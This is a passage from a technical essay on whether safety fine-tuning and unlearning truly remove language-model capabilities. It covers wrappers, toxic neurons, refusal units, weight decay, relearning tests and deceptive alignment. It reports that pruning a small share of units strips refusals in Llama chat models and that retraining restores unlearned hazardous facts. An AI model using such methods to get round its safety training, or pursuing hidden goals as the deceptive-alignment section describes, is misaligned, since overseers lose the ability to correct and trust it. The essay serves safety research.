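Only experiments can show whether real training produces responsive wrappers. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "wrapper" in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* and looked for wrappers in networks whose abilities they could specify in advance.

Jain and colleagues built some of these networks with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. One network counted how often the letter "a" occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count the letter "b". They also trained networks of about 3 million parameters from scratch on strings generated by an artificial grammar. These networks learned five kinds of task, including counting "a", before being fine-tuned to count "b".

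Some of the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut. In the grammar experiments, each of these strings had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a network could keep counting "a" and add one to the result. The added step would be a wrapper around the old ability. Jain and colleagues also varied the share of counting tasks in the original training that involved counting "b", from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent. The shortcut was more useful to a network with little practice at counting "b".

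They located the wrappers by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. To rank the neurons, they multiplied each neuron's weights by the gradient of the loss on the original task, counting "a", which estimates how much the loss would fall if the neuron were removed. In networks with little training on "b" and fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting the 5 to 15 highest-ranked neurons restored much of the ability to count "a" and reduced the ability to count "b". Pruning only deletes weights, so it is unlikely to have built a new counter, and the old one was probably still there.

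Two other methods also suggested that the original mechanism survived fine-tuning. In most conditions, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations) could recover the number of "a"s about as well after fine-tuning as before. The Tracr networks, whose internal computation is easy to inspect, still attended to the letter "a" even though the task was now to count "b".

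Jain and colleagues also found exceptions with both methods. The probes did worse when the learning rate was higher and the network had had little practice at counting "b". In the Tracr networks, attention shifted only when the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. Fine-tuning can therefore change the mechanism, depending on the training settings and on what else in the network could solve the new task.

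Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the grammar networks to count "a" again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Networks whose original training had included counting "b" recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those whose training had included very little of it needed about 3,000. A network that had learned to count "b" but not "a" needed 4,500 steps, and it reached perfect accuracy only with the higher learning rate.

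The advantage over this baseline was therefore smallest where the evidence for a wrapper was clearest. The fastest recoveries have another possible explanation. Counting "b" probably uses some of the same machinery as counting "a", so fine-tuning may have kept that machinery in use and supplied a training signal that preserved it. Jain and colleagues describe these networks as amplifying an ability they already had.

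The networks in the counting experiments also stopped counting "a" only as a side effect of being taught something else. Jain and colleagues came closer to suppression in another experiment, where they trained small language models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. They compared several versions of this fine-tuning with a model whose original training data contained no twists. For the version that suppressed twists most, the table shows the share of stories with a twist as they trained the models to write twists again.

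| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models wrote equally few twists at the start, but the two suppressed models relearned them faster. These figures are rough, since almost all the percentages in the full comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on a small number of stories. One of the other versions left twists in 69 per cent of stories, so its quick recovery is weak evidence about suppression.

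These results support step 4, but they don't show that the abilities survived because the training signal faded. Pruning, probes and relearning speed show only what remains after fine-tuning. Establishing that cause would require measuring the gradient on the mechanism throughout the run.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found a much less localised wrapper in GPT-2 medium, a language model trained on ordinary text, after using DPO to make it less toxic. Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons that each have a key vector and a value vector. The key vector determines when the neuron activates, and the neuron adds the value vector to the model's internal state in proportion to its activation.

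Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then selected the 128 value vectors most closely aligned with the toxic direction. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

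The toxic value vectors hardly changed. Every set of weights that Lee and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Small changes across the earlier layers added up to shift the model's internal state away from the key vectors that activate the toxic neurons.

To confirm this, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic key vectors ten times longer, so that the neurons would activate more easily again. Without further training, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original model's, and the model did not get worse at predicting text in general. The toxic neurons could evidently still promote toxic output. But multiplying by ten is a strong intervention, and the same change was not tested on the original GPT-2, so the result doesn't show how much of the rise came from undoing DPO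 and how much from the amplification itself.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, found this account incomplete. They took models from before DPO training and set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after it. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, changing only those neurons should reproduce most of its effect. Changing the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity reproduced 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17 per cent in Mistral 7B, 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

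Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type. Slightly more than half shifted away from toxicity and the rest shifted towards it, leaving a net reduction. When the researchers copied only the shifts away from toxicity into the original models, GPT-2 and Mistral became less toxic than under DPO, while Llama and Gemma came close to the DPO result. Yang, Sondej and colleagues still conclude that the toxic capability is "thinly masked", but they infer this from how small and widespread the changes are and did not test how quickly the models relearn.

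A distributed wrapper fits the three-weight model, in which 25 weak weights protected the mechanism as well as one strong weight. But both papers suggest that the weights also changed so little because DPO compares the model with its original version and is designed to keep the two close. If this restraint is the main cause, the fading signal may have mattered less to the toxic neurons' survival. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the same restraint explains why their wrapper was spread out, whereas Jain and colleagues found localised ones in networks trained without it.

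Yang, Sondej and colleagues also qualify the idea of dormant neurons. The four models they studied replace ReLU with smoother functions that let small negative activations through, so neurons that seem inactive can still affect the output slightly and receive some gradient.

### Refusal in chat models

Refusals in larger chat models seem to depend on fewer units. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, searched for units that matter for refusing harmful requests but contribute little to general performance. In Llama 2 7B Chat, 1.3 per cent of units fit this description. Removing them raised the success rate of harmful requests sent without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) from 18 to 84 per cent, but lowered average accuracy on general tasks by only 1.3 percentage points.

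In Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing 1.4 per cent of units raised the success rate of harmful requests from 29 to 93 per cent and lowered general accuracy by 3.6 points. Neither this model nor Llama 2 needed training on harmful answers to start giving them, so the ability to comply had survived safety training. A system prompt reduced compliance much more in Llama 2 than in Llama 3. With one in place after the removal, harmful requests succeeded 19 per cent of the time in Llama 2 and 80 per cent of the time in Llama 3.

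The different findings on location are therefore compatible, because a wrapper can consist of a few influential units or of slight changes almost everywhere. The three-weight model requires that the wrapper as a whole affect the output more readily than the mechanism does. None of these studies measured that directly.

### Preventing the wrapper from forming

The model predicts that if something stops the wrapper from growing, training has to reduce the output by weakening the mechanism. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this on facts about celebrities in two 3-billion-parameter language models.

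They first scored how much each neuron contributed to the answers they wanted the models to forget, multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A neuron with a positive score supports the answer, and one with a negative score inhibits it. After most of the common unlearning methods, inhibition had increased more than support had decreased.

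This comparison is hard to interpret on its own because the score uses the gradient of a probability, which includes the probability itself as a factor. A neuron's support for an answer therefore appears to shrink as the answer becomes rare, even if the neuron and its connections have not changed, so a measured drop in support is weak evidence of removal. The growth in inhibition is more informative because it occurred despite this effect.

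Yang, Kim and colleagues found stronger evidence by adding a penalty to gradient difference, an existing method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The penalty limits new inhibition by discouraging changes in the scores of inhibiting neurons. They then retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on other forgotten facts. Llama 3.2 recovered 48 per cent of these under the original method and 15 per cent with the penalty. For Qwen 2.5, recovery fell from 28 to 5 per cent.

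With 30 per cent of the facts in the retraining data, the benefit was about as large in Llama (55 against 14 per cent) but smaller in Qwen (43 against 29 per cent). The penalty also left both models with higher accuracy on the retain set than gradient difference alone. These results suggest that the wrapper was at least part of the reason the facts survived. They don't isolate the effect of the fading signal, because the signal from the gradient-ascent part of the method doesn't fade at the output. So a wrapper can protect a mechanism even under an objective that doesn't saturate, as long as training can keep lowering the output through the wrapper.

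Because of work since 2024, the argument no longer depends on a small, identifiable set of neurons, and some evidence for it now comes from interventions as well as from inspecting finished models. Samanta and colleagues' study of hidden features allows a closer look at what happens to the mechanism.

### Protection from extinction in animal learning

Psychologists described a similar effect long before language models existed. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, an animal learns to predict an event, such as a shock, from cues, such as a tone. Each cue has a weight, and the prediction ŷ is the sum of the weights of all the cues present. After every trial, the weight of each of these cues changes by

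Δw = λ(y − ŷ)

Here y is 1 if the shock occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a learning rate. The difference y − ŷ is the prediction error. All the cues present share this error, so psychologists often call it a "common error term", as *How common is a common error term?* explains.

Suppose the tone fully predicts the shock, with a weight of 1. The experimenter now plays it repeatedly without a shock in an unfamiliar cage, whose weight starts at zero. Because the tone and the cage are both present, their weights fall by the same amount on each trial. Learning stops when the tone's weight is 0.5 and the cage's is −0.5. The prediction is then zero and the animal shows no fear, but half of the old association remains. If the cage's weight changed three times as fast as the tone's, three quarters would remain. Learning theorists call this protection from extinction, because a cue that inhibits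 the response protects another cue's association from being unlearned.

Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) simulated this process in more detail in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*. The cage became an inhibitor in their simulations too, and the association between tone and shock partly survived. They use this result to explain renewal, the return of fear when an animal hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction happened. The inhibitor is missing in the new place, much as relearning or pruning can remove a wrapper.

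The inhibitor protects the old association only while the inhibition lasts. Between trials, the animal sits in the cage with neither tone nor shock. In the original model, the cage's negative weight then produces a prediction below zero, the error becomes positive, and the inhibition wears off. The next tone produces an error again, which further weakens the old association. Paskewitz and colleagues prevent this by not allowing predictions below zero. In support, they cite an experiment in which an inhibitory cue kept its effect after many presentations on its own.

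If inhibition is the obstacle, treatment should restore the prediction error. Extinction in several places does this because each new place lacks the inhibition learned in the last. Experiments have found that it reduces the return of fear. Presenting two cues together after extinguishing them separately also helps, since their remaining weights add up to a new prediction. The Rescorla–Wagner model does not explain why combining three cues protected animals less than combining two. Paskewitz and colleagues recommend keeping the context from becoming inhibitory during exposure therapy, which is much like the penalty on new inhibition in language models. However, the Rescorla–Wagner model has no hidden layers, so its success with animals is not evidence that language models work the same way.

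### Internal objectives that training cannot tell apart

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument about a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. Developers specify the training objective but not the internal one, which is whatever happened to produce good results on the training tasks.

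Their example is an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. In these mazes both objectives can lead to the same actions and the same reward. If they do, step 2 implies that the gradient cannot favour either objective, and training has no error to correct in an agent that seeks red things. When the doors are blue and other objects are red, that agent will competently go to the red objects instead of the doors.

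Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Such a system would also perform well in training, which would put little pressure on its actual objective as long as its behaviour stayed good.

This argument applies even if the internal objective has never caused a visible error, whereas the argument about suppression requires an unwanted output to appear first and then become rare. It is also more speculative, because it assumes that networks contain internal objectives of this kind. The training signal is exactly zero only if the two objectives lead to the same behaviour on every training input. If some training mazes had blue doors and other objects that were red, an agent that seeks red things would lose reward, and training could start to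 correct its objective.

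## What else changes a mechanism whose output is already silent

After training has made the unwanted output rare, two things can still change the mechanism that produces it. Weight decay, the exception to step 1 of the argument, shrinks weights regardless of what the model outputs. The losses on the model's other outputs, which step 2 allows for, still send gradients to every weight that affects those outputs. If either effect is strong enough, the mechanism can disappear even though the suppression objective no longer acts on it.

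### How fast weight decay shrinks an unused weight

Developers usually train large language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, write its update for a single weight as

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay, m and v running averages of the gradient and of its square, and ε a small constant. If the weight receives no gradient from the loss, m is zero and only the first term remains. After T steps the weight has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of its starting value, or about e^(−ηλT). *Straight to Zero* describes 0.1 as the typical value of λ for language models, so how much the weight shrinks depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

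| Learning rate | Steps | Share of an unused weight left (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 90% |
| 0.0003 | 10,000 | 74% |
| 0.0003 | 100,000 | 5% |

The first row resembles a fine-tuning run, and the last row resembles a long run at a learning rate more typical of pretraining. At the lower learning rate, decay would need about 690,000 steps to halve the weight. These figures assume a constant learning rate. If the rate falls linearly to zero over the run, as *Straight to Zero* (2025) recommends, the exponent halves, and 22 per cent of the weight remains in the last row instead of 5 per cent.

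A mechanism can fade faster than its individual weights. If its effect is proportional to the product of two weights, a loss of 1 per cent in each reduces the effect by about 2 per cent, and a loss of 95 per cent in each leaves 0.25 per cent of it. But many networks rescale their internal activations, so shrinking all the weights of a layer equally may change nothing. In that case, weight decay weakens a mechanism only if the mechanism's weights shrink relative to those still in use.

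Decay also weakens the wrapper. In the three-weight model of the previous section, the unwanted output would then begin to return, and the suppression loss would strengthen the wrapper and further weaken the mechanism. The mechanism can only shrink in this process, so decay eventually removes it, but this takes a very long time at fine-tuning settings.

An older way of combining Adam with weight decay shrinks unused weights much faster than AdamW does. It adds the decay term, λ times the weight, to the gradient before Adam rescales it. When the loss gradient has vanished, the decay term is the whole gradient, and Adam enlarges it to a step of about the learning rate, η. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight of 0.02 would shrink to almost zero in roughly 2,000 steps, once Adam's running averages have adjusted, while AdamW would remove only 0.2 per cent of it in the same time. This applies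 only to a weight that receives no gradient from other examples, since even small gradients can be much larger than the decay term.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found that the older method left 24 per cent of the feedforward units in a 30-million-parameter language model nearly unused, compared with 0.9 per cent for AdamW. When they kept the older method but balanced each unit's decay, the share fell to 1.3 per cent. They conclude that a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large compared with the part of its update that does not come from the gradient, such as decay. A suppressed mechanism that has lost its gradient fails this condition, although nobody had suppressed the neurons in this study.

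### Cleanup in grokking

The best-known case of weight decay removing an unused solution comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all number pairs. The network memorised the training answers within 1,400 passes through the data. By pass 9,400 it had also built a general method that turns numbers into rotations and adds the angles.

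Both solutions answered the training pairs correctly, but the general method used smaller weights. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised solution faded, the sum of squared weights dropped sharply, and the network began to answer new pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues call this phase cleanup and attribute it to weight decay.

The decay was far stronger than in ordinary fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, an unused weight lost 0.1 per cent per step. Each pass was a single step, so the 4,600 steps of the cleanup phase would have shrunk such a weight to about 1 per cent of its starting value. In a fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, the same shrinkage would take 4.6 million steps.

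The memorised solution was redundant, whereas a wrapper opposes the mechanism it suppresses. Weight decay should still favour removing both the wrapper and the mechanism, as an example from *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) helps to show. A model with three weights has to fit one training example, which requires only that the weights add up to 3. Training first reaches some combination with this sum, and decay then moves the weights directly towards the smallest such combination, (1, 1, 1). If training first reaches (4, −2, 1), the second weight cancels part of the first, much as a wrapper cancels a mechanism, and decay gradually removes this cancellation without changing the output.

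Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a general version of this result for very small weight decay. Training first behaves as if there were no decay and settles where the gradient of the loss is zero, then drifts slowly through such solutions towards smaller weights. The drift becomes noticeable after about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is a million steps for the fine-tuning run above. Their proof assumes that the weights would stay bounded without decay. This excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because cross-entropy keeps making the weights larger. The theorem therefore does not directly cover the usual ways of suppressing a language model's answers.

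Researchers disagree about how much grokking depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic with no weight decay and with steadily growing weights, and therefore rejects the cleanup account. This result shows that a network can learn to generalise without its weights shrinking overall, but not whether the memorised solution survived, which is what matters for suppression.

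*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes a network on another task that had already grokked and then continued training under different levels of weight decay. Without decay, accuracy fell by only 0.009, so decay was not necessary to preserve the general method, but it did drive the later compression of the weights.

Raising weight decay to remove a silent mechanism faster also risks weakening everything that the training data do not reinforce strongly enough, including what the model should keep. In the AdamW runs of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models with larger decay (λ) tended to grok sooner, and at λ = 0.1 grokking was late and slow. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 combinations of learning rate and decay for addition modulo 23. In its examples, when decay shrank unused weights by 0.003 per cent per step, the network only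 memorised the training data. At 0.028 per cent it grokked, and at 0.18 per cent it first fitted the training data and then forgot it.

### A suppressed feature in a small autoencoder

Gradients from other tasks can act much faster than decay. Samanta and colleagues studied them in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input lists the strengths of 16 features. A feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and then has a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder E compresses the 16 numbers into four, and a decoder U with a bias b for each output rebuilds them:

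reconstruction = ReLU(UEx + b)

Each feature's column of E determines how that feature contributes to the four hidden numbers. In the main experiments, feature B's column had a length of 0.2 and pointed in exactly the opposite direction to feature A's column.

To suppress B, Samanta and colleagues added the square of B's output to the loss. The loss still rewarded accurate reconstruction of B, but the penalty had 16 times as much weight. The loss was therefore lowest when B's output was one seventeenth of its true strength, and in many models training pushed it almost to zero. None of these runs used weight decay.

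They first kept the encoder fixed during suppression and then restored a single number, B's bias, to its earlier value. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random input containing B above a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 100 models, restoring the bias raised the average AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815, compared with 0.853 in a matched group of 30 models before suppression. B still raised its own score inside the suppressed models, but the bias kept that score below zero, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Recovery was incomplete, since a threshold that allowed about 1 per cent false alarms caught only 35.5 per cent of the inputs with B.

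Another repair, replacing B's hidden score with its absolute value, failed the same test. It also made the output larger, but AUROC fell to 0.159 because the repaired output responded more strongly to A than to B.

B's representation was guaranteed to survive because the encoder was fixed. The bias result therefore shows that a small change can hide usable information, but it doesn't show whether training would have preserved that information. The result also depends on the architecture. With an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688, still below its original value, which suggests that suppression had also changed the extra layer.

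In another version, Samanta and colleagues replaced the output ReLU with GELU, a smoother function. Suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output still ranked the inputs almost as well as before, with AUROC falling only from 0.853 to 0.851. Restoring the bias made the output larger without improving the ranking.

### Training only the other outputs

When the encoder could learn at the same rate as the decoder during suppression, the length of B's column fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing. So the mechanism had not survived, which looks like a counterexample to the suppression argument.

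To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues returned to 30 models they had suppressed with a fixed encoder. They unfroze the encoder and trained each model for another 5,000 steps in three ways. They then trained two kinds of probe to detect B from the four hidden numbers. One was linear, and the other combined many small decision trees so it could also detect nonlinear patterns.

| Further training | Length of B's column | Linear probe (AUROC) | Tree probe (AUROC) | Tree probe with noise (AUROC) |
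|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other 15 outputs, B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other 15 outputs, B set to zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

B's own objective, which included the suppression penalty, shortened the column by only 12 per cent, as the suppression argument predicts. The losses on the other outputs shortened it by almost 99 per cent, although none of them had a term for B. When B never appeared in the inputs, the same losses left its column unchanged.

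The tree probe shows that some information about B survived even in the most heavily eroded models. Its score of 0.718 was well above guessing, but fell to 0.506 when Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10 per cent of the typical size of the hidden state before suppression. In a simulation without noise, a sufficiently sensitive probe can detect even a very small contribution. They did not measure whether the models would relearn B faster than a never-trained baseline would learn it, so the remaining trace might or might not speed up relearning.

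The effect was also less complete in models that learned their own encoders without any imposed geometry. In these models, suppression with a trainable encoder lowered the tree probe's score from 0.904 to 0.777 and the noisy score from 0.753 to 0.585.

### Why interference erodes a feature

Four hidden numbers cannot represent 16 features separately, so whenever B is present, its contribution disturbs the reconstruction of the other features. B appears independently of them, so it carries no information that helps predict them. It only adds noise to the other outputs, which become more accurate as its contribution shrinks. In the experiment, their error fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152, although most of this improvement also occurred when B was set to zero.

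Samanta and colleagues prove this under simplified conditions. Let v be B's column in the encoder, σ² the variance of B's strength, r the values of the other features, and C(r) the effect of the hidden state on the other outputs. If B is independent of r, and the rest of the network stays fixed and responds linearly to B, the loss on the other outputs is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where n is the number of features and H is the average of C(r)ᵀC(r). The added term is the average squared disturbance that B causes. It is never negative, and under gradient flow it makes v shrink according to

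dv/dt = −(2σ²/n) Hv

Unlike the suppression signal, this signal does not depend on the probability or size of the unwanted output, so it continues to change the mechanism after the output is silent. It weakens as v itself shrinks and fades only when the contribution is nearly gone.

H is zero along directions of the hidden state that none of the other outputs use, so the erosion leaves any part of v in those directions unchanged. A network with more of these directions could keep a silent mechanism in one of them without affecting its other outputs.

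Because of the factor σ², the erosion depends on how often the training data activate the mechanism. If B appeared in one input in a thousand instead of one in ten, its variance would be about 90 times smaller, and the contribution would shrink about 90 times more slowly. If B never appears, the variance is zero and the contribution does not shrink, as in the experiment with B set to zero. Ordinary retained data may contain few inputs that activate a dangerous capability, especially if developers have filtered such inputs out.

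*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives a related limit for unlearning by training on random labels for the forget set. Further fine-tuning on retained data changes the part of the model involved in processing those data, but does not remove the directions tied to the forgotten examples.

### Parts that useful tasks also need

Interference erodes B because B is useless to the other outputs. If B tended to co-occur with a retained feature, its contribution would help predict that feature, and the same losses could preserve part of it. Samanta and colleagues note this as a limit of their theorem. Language models contain many such correlations. For example, a model that has to forget how to make a toxin still needs the chemistry that explains medicines, and text about medicines will activate some of the same computations.

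Shared parts also resist weight decay. Suppose the unwanted logit is the product of a shared weight s and a specific weight c, and only the useful tasks still produce gradients. When decay reduces s, the useful tasks get worse, and their gradient pushes s back up until the two forces balance. No gradient restores c, so after 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, c has lost 95 per cent of its strength, while s may have lost almost nothing. The product then keeps 5 per cent of its original strength, compared with 0.25 per cent if s had also been unused. Relearning is also easier, because only c has to be rebuilt and the gradient on c is proportional to s.

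The shared part, s, can survive even when suppression has succeeded, because a never-trained baseline that had learned the same useful tasks would also have it. Under the definition of removal used here, a model that has kept s but entirely lost the specific part, c, has had the mechanism removed, even though much of the machinery remains. Only c can make relearning faster than in the baseline.

Two features can also share a direction in the hidden state without sharing weights, and training may then separate them even when a direct edit to the hidden state cannot. In the autoencoder, A and B lay on the same axis. When Samanta and colleagues projected this axis out of the hidden state, the error on A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Gradient descent could shorten one feature's encoder column without shortening the other's, because A and B had separate columns. Separating features this way is probably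 harder in a language model, where the same weights process many kinds of text.

Other training can also strengthen a mechanism that remains after suppression. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data can restore forgotten content that the data do not contain. Whether further training weakens or strengthens a silent mechanism therefore depends on how the mechanism's contribution relates to the new task. Selective unlearning methods aim to control this relationship.

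### When the mechanism is likely to survive

The suppression argument is strongest for a short fine-tuning run at the end of development, because decay removes almost nothing in so few steps. Many developers also freeze the original weights during fine-tuning and train only a small set of added weights, so neither decay nor interference can change the original mechanism, just as nothing could change B's representation while the encoder was fixed.

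The argument is weaker if a developer suppresses a behaviour early and then continues pretraining for a long time. Weight decay has time to shrink the parts of the mechanism that nothing else uses, and training on varied text creates more chances for interference to change the mechanism. The text may also contain examples of the unwanted behaviour, which would teach it again.

Leaving such examples out avoids reteaching the output, but it also removes inputs that activate the mechanism, and with them most of the interference. Data that activate the mechanism without rewarding its output would be more useful, provided its contribution acts as noise in the remaining tasks. For language models, this is still a prediction based on a network with four hidden units.

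## What rapid relearning shows about what was left behind

Most of the evidence that suppressed mechanisms survive comes from relearning. Researchers fine-tune a suppressed model, see the behaviour return after a little training, and conclude that the model had kept the mechanism behind it. The conclusion depends on how much training a model that never had the behaviour would need to reach the same result.

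### The inference and its baseline

Suppose a suppressed model and a never-trained baseline give the unwanted output with the same low probability. We train both on the same data, with the same optimiser and learning rate, until each reaches the same higher probability. If the suppressed model needs far less training, its weights must contain something the baseline's weights lack that is useful for the behaviour.

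The starting probabilities have to match because the relearning gradient is large wherever the output is rare. For a model with two possible answers, gradient flow on the relearning loss −ln p raises the logit at a rate of

dz/dt = (1 − p) ‖∂z/∂w‖²

where ‖∂z/∂w‖² is the sum of the squared sensitivities of the logit to all the weights. At equal p, only the second factor can differ. In the toy model with a gate, the suppressed model and its twin with a weak association both start at a probability of 0.15 per cent. The second factor is 98 for the suppressed model and 1.2 for the twin, so relearning starts about 80 times as fast in the suppressed model.

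The baseline also needs the same related knowledge, such as the chemistry that makes an unfamiliar toxin easier to learn about.

Even with a fair baseline, rapid relearning doesn't show whether the "something useful" is the whole mechanism, a fragment of it, or weights from which training can easily rebuild it. In all three cases, a large advantage over the baseline means that removal has failed, because removal is defined by how hard it is to restore the behaviour. The lack of an advantage is less informative. In the three-weight model with k = 5, more than half of the mechanism survived, but a model with no mechanism would have relearned almost as fast, because the wrapper weight alone could easily move the output.

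Researchers have used four kinds of data for relearning, and each leaves room for a different alternative explanation.

| Relearning data | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The forgotten items | The data teach the items again | Never-trained baseline given the same data |
| Some forgotten items, with others held out | The items give clues about one another | Facts that don't help anyone guess the others |
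| Related public text | The text supports good guesses or repairs damaged fluency | Baseline trained on the same text, or answers nobody could guess |
| Retained or unrelated data | General ability produces the right answer | Model retrained without the forget set |

### Retraining on the same items

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a transformer with about 810,000 weights to complete a prompt with a secret string. They then suppressed the secret with edits to different parts of the network, fine-tuned each edited model on the secret, and counted the steps until the secret's probability exceeded 0.9. Recovery took one step after an edit to the value matrices, which determine what information an attention head passes on. It took two steps after an edit to the embeddings, the same as for the unedited model, and three after edits that included the feedforward layers.

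Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. But the unedited model, which already gave the secret with a probability close to one, took more steps than one of the edited models, so a count of one, two or three steps is too coarse to compare the edits. Rupa and Andy also don't report how many steps a never-trained network needs to learn the secret. With a high enough learning rate, a small network might learn a short string from scratch in three steps, and then the secret's quick return would not be evidence that it survived the edit.

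The embedding result adds to the doubt about what rapid relearning shows. In another experiment, Rupa and Andy set the embeddings of the secret's tokens to zero. This cut the secret's probability by more than five orders of magnitude and also reduced the performance of a probe for memorised text to chance, which no other intervention in their study did. If they used the same edit in the relearning test, the most thorough erasure in the study took only two steps to reverse.

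A baseline can also show that slow relearning is still faster than learning from scratch, as it was for the slowest of Jain and colleagues' counting networks.

### Retraining on some items and testing others

A cleaner design never trains on the facts that it tests. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Let θ be the weights of the original model, U the unlearning procedure, and Y the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The procedure has removed the information if

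I(U(θ), Y) = 0

I is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. In that case, the weights after unlearning would look the same if the true answer had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with the held-out facts test from the first section. They randomly split independent facts into a training set T and a test set V, make the model unlearn both, fine-tune it on T, and measure its accuracy on V. Training on T can undo a wrapper that covers both sets.

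They mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The questions covered the years of historical events, academic subjects from MMLU, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP, an unlearning benchmark. They removed WMDP questions that relied on the same information and split MMLU by subject so that T and V had little in common. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that suppressing the facts in one format would not be mistaken for forgetting them.

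Three unlearning methods went through this test: gradient difference, training on random wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5 per cent. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

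The original model gets the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format cancels out. The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88 per cent with every method.

A recovery rate of 88 per cent overstates how much of the knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If each question has four options and the original model scores 60 per cent, random guessing would give a recovery rate of 42 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would correspond to an accuracy of about 53 per cent, or 79 per cent of the original's advantage over guessing, so the knowledge would still be far from removed.

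For facts about the real world, this design relies on the argument that no model could infer the facts in V from those in T, instead of on a never-trained baseline. Deeb and Roger checked this argument for one dataset of made-up names and birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning before unlearning. Unlearning seemed more robust for fine-tuned facts than for knowledge from pretraining, so tests on invented facts may make a method look better than it is. But *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reports that no method came close to halving accuracy after retraining on any dataset, even at strengths that began to destroy the model.

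In the comments on that post, one reader objected that the test might be too strict. Perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a hole of the same shape, which a little training on related text could fill. Roger replied that attackers could use such a hole too. For example, if unlearning had replaced every fact with its opposite, someone could recover the facts by reversing the answers. The independence of T and V also answers the objection, because a hole that only makes new facts easier to learn would not restore facts that the training data never mention. High accuracy on V therefore means that the model still had information about V.

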